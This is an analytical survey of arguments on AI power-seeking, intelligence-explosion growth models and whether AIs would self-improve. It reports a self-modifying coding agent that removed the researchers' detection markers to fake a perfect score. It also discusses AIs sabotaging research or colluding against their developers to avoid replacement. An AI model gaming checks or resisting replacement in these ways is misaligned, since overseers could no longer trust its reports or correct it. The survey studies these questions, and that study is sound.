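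Thorstad objects by imagining that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If there are nine end states outside Dreamland and ninety-one inside, shuffling the rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time, whereas a single shutdown state would have had it only 10 per cent of the time. If these percentages are a good guide to behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If they aren't, because any sensible agent would see little difference between the states in Dreamland, then they are no better a guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

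A defender of the theorem could reply, probably correctly, that agents could plausibly care about far more differences in the outside world than in Dreamland. But this reply assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, whatever it would do if someone shuffled them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided becoming one by luck. He could also commit many other crimes against her, and each adds to the permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. An agent that can learn values from reasonably good training might be in a similar position.

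Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some rewards in an orbit more likely than others, but they suspected that rewards without bad incentives would be hard to find. The disagreement is therefore about how values learned in training carry over to new situations, which counting permutations cannot settle.

### Easy and hard to please

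Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis using weaker assumptions about goals. He drops the discounted sum of rewards and lets the agent value final outcomes in any way. Each available strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. One position offers more power than another if it includes all the other's lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might when having more money would help the agent buy whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and would accept a small enough risk of failure to reach it.

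Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over five possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other four equally likely. A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/7 and leaves each of the others at 1/7.

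| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 6/7 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |

The easily pleased agent wants the veto and the other agent wants the boost, so we can't predict which position an agent will seek without knowing which kind it is.

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for the agent, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis would predict much more about an agent with a good chance of near-total control than about one among many powerful rivals. Seeking power among such rivals is dangerous and may mean giving up things the agent values, such as a quiet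 private life. An agent could still decline to seek power if its prospects were already very good or if it objected strongly enough to seeking it.

Even absolute power need not take power away from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises only when they want different toppings and stop deferring.

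### Keeping options open and growing

An agent that keeps its options open may later give them up. In the example with the two junctions, for most goals, a patient agent avoids shutdown, then picks its favourite door and stays behind it for ever. Its power there is 1/2, the same as after shutdown. The theorem of Turner and colleagues predicts the agent's choice at the first junction, but it does not imply that the agent's power will keep rising afterwards.

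The formal measure also leaves out much of what people ordinarily call growth. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent that could rebuild a useful tool in one step would therefore have almost as much power without the tool as with it.

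An optimal agent can't gain competence, because it already makes the best possible choice in every state. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider a less able agent and measure its power by the best policy it knows. Their example has five end states, two of which are nearly impossible to find by trial and error. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach three of the end states, its power is 3/4, and once it can reach all five, it is 5/6. The environment stays the same, so the increase comes from the agent's growing competence. The example doesn't show that an agent would choose to learn.

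Tarsney comes closer to showing that. Better thinking can extract more information from the same evidence, and free information never removes a lottery from an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. So an agent with random goals is at least as likely to accept a free improvement of this kind as to refuse it. The result applies to one improvement at a time and assumes that the improvement is free and leaves the agent's goals unchanged.

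Only the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares covers growth over time, and that growth is in resources. The agent can use the resources it gains from one action to gain more, as when energy from the first solar panels goes into making more of them. Resources in the model can also include technology, so the agent may acquire better methods as well as more energy. It stops acquiring resources when more would not improve the final result. An agent that wanted only ten towers would have no reason to touch the desert. The agent plans perfectly throughout, knows what each action will do and loses nothing by waiting. None of these theorems covers an agent that gets better at planning and uses that improvement to improve further.

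## How gains in AI capability can speed up further gains

An agent that uses each improvement to make the next one may progress faster and faster, but this isn't guaranteed. Good argued that once a machine could design better machines than people can, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". That conclusion is too strong, because progress could slow down even if each machine designed a better one. For example, one machine might take a year to design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and the successor might take two years to find another 5 per cent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the improvement loop runs into a bottleneck.

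In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
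3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Together these premises imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers's timescale is generous, since he uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention, so allowing for them limits the claim in much the same way as the phrase "unless constrained".

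He supports the third premise with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But the thesis covers the size of each step, not its duration, and each step could take longer than the last. Economists have since built models that include timing.

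### A model of the loop

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI does with a fixed stock of computer chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Then efficiency *A* is proportional to *Q*^*r*, where *Q* is cumulative research effort.

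Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort per month is then proportional to *A*, so *Q* grows at a rate proportional to *A*/*Q*, and *A* grows *r* times as fast as that. Since *Q* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

*A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). Successive doublings take less time when *r* is above 1 and more time when it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

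| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 months | 11 months | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

At *r* = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. The popular term "singularity" comes from this mathematical result, though physical limits would stop the growth first. At *r* = 1.07, the formula also reaches infinity, but only after more than 22 years, and for the first decade the growth would be hard to distinguish from a steady exponential. Much of the literature is about whether *r* exceeds 1, but growth with *r* barely above 1 would not look like what most people mean by an explosion.

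The length of the first doubling in software efficiency matters as much as *r*. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do the whole job of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would therefore speed up at once, before the feedback loop accelerated it further. If the first doubling then took one month, software would become eight times as efficient in seven months even with *r* = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

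MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) do not rely on *r* in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that efficiency gains of about tenfold a year and a 2.5-fold annual growth in chips could expand the "AI population" 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If those trends last until AI does as much research as people do, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

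The model assumes that AI already does all the research, that *r* never changes, and that researchers need no resources except the chips they run on. It ignores the months that companies spend training each new AI system. It also sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so enough researchers could finish everything immediately, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Finally, it treats progress as an increase in the number of AI workers and leaves out any increase in their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

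### Estimates of *r*

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which give an *r* of 1.07.

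The earlier estimates come from several branches of computing. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used chess programs, and *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used computer vision. Eth and Davidson drew on several fields. The ranges below come from Tadepalli's comparison, and the studies did not all calculate them the same way.

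| Study | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

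Most of the ranges include 1, and the data behind them are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by counting published papers. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the "residual connections" in today's language models draw heavily on computer vision research. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

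Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues list published figures ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Combining these with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would put *r* between about 0.5 and 2.7.

Tadepalli also argues that a single *r* cannot settle the question, because it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore has two requirements. Efficiency must rise fast enough to supply more automated researchers, or a fixed amount of automated labour has to cover more and more tasks. The share of research tasks that AI can do at all must also rise fast enough, or the tasks that still need people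 will limit progress.

Outsiders cannot observe the share of research tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. On this measure the return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, so the efficiency return of 1.07 is the more likely obstacle. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both requirements held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. His model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

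Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, and how much algorithmic improvements raise the index. Using rough values for the first and third, they estimate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

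Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain and possibly nil. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true return per point may have been even lower. They also expect that return to rise, because an extra point should be worth more in a model that can nearly do a researcher's job than in one that can barely write a sentence.

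### Whether scarce chips would block the loop

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company with enough chips for a hundred experiments a month could add a million automated researchers and still run only a hundred experiments a month. It would presumably choose better experiments, but it's unclear how far that would make up for the ones it can't run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace chips, and an explosion remains possible if *r* is high enough. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a constant human staff could set it off. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider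 this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing power and thinking easily replace each other. But the leading models also grew enormously, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as they are. When they counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

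Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms ease the compute bottleneck by reducing the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to keep up with the best models. Whitfill and Wu note that the same advance that makes a test run go further also makes the leading model more advanced, so the number of frontier-sized runs a company can do stays the same. In that case, the bottleneck would ease only if AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. A researcher who could learn as much from a run at a thousandth of full scale could do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale run.

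The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, their results would not be affected. If it changed over time, the second estimate could be invalid, because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. The two figures differ so much for the same company in the same year that there is little reason to trust a single ratio for four companies over a decade.

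Ho and Whitfill also tried an intermediate case, σ = 1, in which a lack of chips slows research without stopping it. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. Automated researchers can then expand only the remaining third, which cuts the effective *r* to a third of its value. Even their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. This is the most serious numerical objection to a software explosion, although it too relies on guesses about what companies spend.

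Chips may matter for training as well. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme case, capability would equal

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, even a perfect automated researcher would have to wait for more chips.

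All of this assumes a fixed number of chips, which is reasonable over a few months but not over several years. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips for further research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can help sustain an acceleration even where the software loop alone is too weak to sustain it, though they expect the economic loop to be slower.

### The pace of progress in 2026

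In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's March 2025 report. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and they usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation.

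The shorter doubling time could result from a strengthening loop or from companies spending more on chips and staff. It is also weak evidence about whether *r* exceeds 1. Putting the new rate into Tadepalli's model raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1 but does not change the efficiency return, which is the one near the threshold. He calculated that knowing the growth of time horizons exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45 per cent.

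Long horizons are also hard to measure. As of January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and its upper bound for one leading model's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, describes a two-hour task as one that a newly hired worker could finish in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time, so an experienced researcher may be able to do the work of a 27-hour horizon in rather less than 27 hours.

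In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of computing power from the growth in capability. If they overstated the growth in computing power, they understated the growth in efficiency, and *r* could be higher than the published figures. Kaplan's account is also evidence against the extreme case in which algorithms can't advance without ever larger training runs. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress, and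 Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

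This kind of speed-up shows that the loop exists, but not that it is strong enough to accelerate on its own. A laboratory could work twice as fast with AI, but its progress would still slow if each further improvement took more than twice as much work. The speed-up is also easy to exaggerate. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, AI that makes the other half four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Still, the trend in time horizons is directly relevant to the forecasts, which concern when AI will take over research.

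### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a coding agent that modifies itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. The agent consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines tasks it has failed and changes its own code to produce a new version. The system then tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions join the archive even if they score lower than the agents that produced them, since a poor version may lead to a good one later.

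After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had learned to make several attempts and choose among them, improvements that carry over to later tasks. The agents used the same programming ability to solve the tests and to modify themselves, so an agent that became better at programming could in principle also become better at improving itself. A comparison system did worse when the part that made the modifications never changed.

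The language model stayed the same, so the agent was improving only the smaller part of what made it capable. Its creators also kept the tests and the procedure for choosing parents unchanged. One agent was asked to stop inventing the results of tools it had never run. It removed the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results, and got a perfect score on their measure.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, addresses a weakness in the original system. An agent that scores well on tests is not necessarily good at producing better agents, so choosing parents by their own scores can waste effort on lineages that stop improving. The newer system judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. It produced a coding agent that matched the best human-designed ones on a version of SWE-bench. The result supports the distinction Liu and colleagues draw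 between an agent and its improver, since progress in one did not reliably predict progress in the other.

AI has also improved the training of models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found changes to algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Halving the training time would take about seventy successive gains of that size. None of these systems has shown later improvements coming faster because of earlier ones, which is the crucial feature of an explosion.

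### Objections to an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that nobody has supplied evidence strong enough to support it. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. For example, the computer chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density on schedule.

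The chip example is weaker than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times if it did so every two years. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so *r* in the growth model was about 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if the chips themselves had been doing the research and nothing else had limited it. Chip-making did have another limit, since every new generation needed expensive factories. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if they are steep enough, which is why the estimates of *r* matter.

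Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If each doubling of efficiency adds 50 rating points and *r* is 2, each 50-point gain takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1, the rating rises at a constant rate, which few people would call an explosion.

His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version in which a training process has two parts and AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the computing power, reducing one part's use to zero only halves the total, however clever the AI. Progress speeds up, then stalls until AI can improve the other part as well. A part may also be near its limit already. One that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. AI seems likely to speed up work that is easy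 to check, such as making existing models run faster, before it speeds up the search for new kinds of model.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), machine-learning researcher François Chollet argues against the idea that a mind could make itself smarter in isolation. He holds that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, and that most human ability comes from the books, tools and institutions of civilisation rather than from individual brains. He adds that no person has designed something more intelligent than a person. Civilisation might do so, in his view, but it already improves itself, and science has needed exponentially growing resources to sustain roughly linear progress.

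Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that humans, whose brains were shaped by life on the savannah, went on to build rockets, so an intelligence can solve problems very different from those it evolved to solve. Science is also an imperfect precedent, because better AI research produces AIs that are better at research, while better science has not yet given scientists better brains. Neither reply undermines Chollet's emphasis on civilisation, which suggests that the relevant unit is a whole laboratory, with its staff, records and thousands of AI copies. Most of the economic models already describe something like this.

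Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of accelerating growth seriously but expect growth to level off eventually in an S-shaped curve, as it normally does in finite systems. AI could run short of high-quality data, though they think that training on data AI generates for itself, in simulations and in the real world, may solve this fairly smoothly. More advanced models might also need far more computing power to run, which would cancel some of the gains in efficiency, but the cost of a fixed amount of AI work has been falling fast. They say it is unknown where the curve will bend. If it bent only after a thousandfold gain, that would do little to ease fears of an intelligence explosion, so the objection needs an estimate of the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they meet power and other limits, and that algorithms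 could become perhaps 1,000 times more efficient over the same period.

### A company's loop and an agent's loop

The growth model does not include an AI's motives, so *r* is the same whether automated researchers work because engineers assigned them the task or because they hope to become more powerful. Tadepalli assumes that a profit-seeking company divides the chips and the work, which was roughly true in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, and people made that allocation. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself because its creators had built a procedure for it to do so.

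AI is taking over some of the judgement in AI research as well as the labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, in which Claude models and human researchers made research decisions. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and a model from April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time. A system that chose its own experiments and approved the results would have much more influence over its successor than one that only writes the code it is asked for. It might use that influence to pursue its own goals, unless it had reason to expect that the successor would not share them.

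An agent would improve much faster by staying at the company, which has more chips, and doing its assigned research than by leaving to improve itself alone. In the growth model, the first doubling of efficiency requires a fixed amount of new research, whoever does it. If *r* is 1, that amount equals all the research done so far. If a company with a million automated researchers needs 12 months for this, an agent with a thousand copies of itself and the same starting knowledge needs about a thousand years. The real gap would be smaller, because researchers on large teams duplicate one another's work and the agent could copy published discoveries, but it would still be large.

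## Whether an agent would risk its goals to improve itself

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists goal preservation alongside self-improvement as a common instrumental goal, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future versions still pursue them. Self-improvement and goal preservation conflict when a change that would make the agent more competent might also alter its goals. Retraining a neural network is such a change, because nobody can yet improve a network's abilities and be sure that its goals will stay the same. An automated researcher that helps train its company's next model may therefore be helping to build a system with different goals from its own.

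Suppose an agent expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is. An improvement would multiply this by *G*, but with probability *q* the improved version would have other goals, and the original goal would then get only *D*. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − *q*)*G* + *qD* > 1.

If the altered version would merely ignore the old goal, *D* is 0. A doubling of capability is worth any risk below 50 per cent, and a tenfold gain any risk below 90 per cent. If the altered version would do serious damage by the old goal's standards, so that *D* is −10, the limits fall to about 8 per cent for a doubling and 45 per cent for a tenfold gain. An agent that has already achieved most of what it wants has little to gain, so it should accept almost no risk.

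### Salib's argument

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. He assumes the usual case for fearing advanced AI is right: capable systems can have almost any goal, tend to seek power and are hard to align. He then applies it to an AI that is considering creating a more capable successor. If the AI can't align the successor, it faces the same danger from the successor that its own builders face from it.

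1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the improved version.
2. It would probably recognise this danger before it knew how to remove it.
3. AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to prevent it.

An AI that copied its own training objective into its successor could still fail to pass on its goals. Salib illustrates this with a machine trained to make paperclips. If the objective rewards each machine only for its own paperclips, the first machine has built itself a competitor. Giving both machines a single shared objective doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can learn to value something that merely went along with reward. The first machine may have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first machine never valued the paperclips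 themselves and would see the result as a disaster. To pass on its real goal, it would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which people don't know how to do either.

Salib's evidence resembles the CoinRun case. A program rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to collect every key, and kept doing so when researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests. Salib adds that an AI that edits itself instead of building a successor runs the same risk, because once its goals had changed, it would not try to change them back.

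Salib supports the second premise by ranking three abilities by difficulty. To recognise the danger, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Improving AI requires both this knowledge and advanced research skill. Alignment is harder still, since most ways of making a more capable AI would presumably produce an unaligned one. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until someone solves alignment, at least if the AIs get to decide.

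The prediction may not follow even if this ranking is right, because an agent may understand a risk and still think it worth taking, as the inequality shows. Salib mentions that the chief executives of all three major AI laboratories signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept building it. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute him, because companies decided to train the new models and the AIs had little influence on that decision.

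Salib also considers what would happen if AI learned alignment before it could improve itself. It could then improve without risking its goals, which sounds dangerous for people. He replies that this is likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people would probably solve it too. But a problem that is easy for a machine can still be hard for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an AI might learn to understand and edit its own parameters, or design a more comprehensible kind of AI. Either could let it improve itself without risking its goals, while people still couldn't control it.

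### Rivals and replacement

A cautious agent might still improve itself because it expects a rival to do so first. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because there may be only a few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and exact copies could infer one another's plans. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise predicts that agents able to read one another's code could cooperate, or even collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans can't detect. It adds that nearly all the possible designs are unexplored.

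Cooperation of this kind may require a skill the agents lack, which is reading another AI's parameters well enough to trust it. An AI that could do this with a rival could probably do it with its successor too, and would then have less reason to fear self-improvement. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that making code comprehensible to another AI may be hard. Exact copies avoid this difficulty, but it remains for competitors' models.

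Choosing not to improve itself also doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals survive, since people will probably go on building better models and stop running old ones. Salib suggests that AIs might respond by sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data or planting bugs. The threat of replacement could also make the agent more willing to risk its goals. If it expects to achieve only 0.1 units before its company retires it, the right-hand side of the inequality falls from 1 to 0.1. With *D* at 0, the agent would then accept up to a 95 per cent risk of losing its goals to double its capability.

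### Improvements that leave goals alone

Some kinds of improvement endanger an agent's goals much more than others. The table lists them roughly from safest to riskiest for an agent that can't yet align a successor.

| Improvement | What changes | Danger to the agent's goals |
|---|---|---|
| More money or computing power | Nothing inside the agent | Very low |
| New tools and saved scripts | The software around the agent | Low |
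| A faster program with the same outputs | The agent's code | Low if it can check that the outputs match |
| Exact copies | The number of agents | Low if they want the same outcome, high if each wants to do the work itself |
| Further training | The agent's parameters | Substantial |
| A new model trained from scratch | Everything | Highest |

Salib sees problems even with the safer kinds of self-improvement. He thinks better hardware might require the agent to build a semiconductor factory, which people would be more likely to notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. But an agent can rent computing power without building anything. Extra speed might change which plans the agent prefers, since waiting for a person to reply would seem to take much longer, though that is a much smaller change than retraining.

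Salib's objection to copies is that an agent's goals may refer to the agent itself. If an agent wants to maximise the metal that it personally bends, each copy is a competitor. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for its own actions. But a system rewarded for fixing bugs could easily come to want the bugs fixed, whoever fixes them. As Salib's example of paperclips and bending shows, the learned goal can differ from the rewarded one, so the reward scheme alone can't show that copies would be rivals. He also warns that large groups can act in ways none of their members want, as corporations do. That risk is a good reason for an agent to limit or supervise its copies, but a weaker reason to make none.

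### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent could eliminate the risk if it could prove that its successor would be safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on such proofs. They asked when an agent could approve a successor that follows the same rule, which could then approve another, and so on. Researchers call this "tiling" because the successive versions form a repeating pattern, according to *Tiling Agents*, an entry in an online reference work.

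The agent can't check each of its successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will think of actions that the agent can't. The agent instead needs a general argument that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that whatever the successor has proved safe is in fact safe. If both use the same proof system, the second step requires the agent to trust every proof that its own system could produce. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy.

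To see why, let S be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, the bridge is safe." Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and combine this with S to prove that the bridge is safe. If the system trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the bridge is safe. It has now shown that if S is provable, the bridge is safe. This is S itself, so the system has proved S, and it follows that the bridge is safe, even though nobody has inspected it. The same reasoning works for any other statement, so a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove anything.

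An agent can still trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. Suppose the first agent has five extra assumptions, each of which justifies trust in the system below it. Its successor has four, the next has three, and the fifth successor has none, so it can't approve a sixth. Each generation might be faster and better informed than the last, but it would accept fewer proofs.

Later researchers have avoided the obstacle in several ways. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that don't. Other researchers replace proof with probability. Abram Demski, who still works on tiling, describes these researchers' progress in *Seeking Collaborators*. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed "reflective oracles", which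 let agents hold probabilistic beliefs about themselves and similar agents. But these agents can look up the result of any computation, including their own future decisions, which no real computer can do. This ability also makes trust easy, because the agents can foresee every action they would have to trust.

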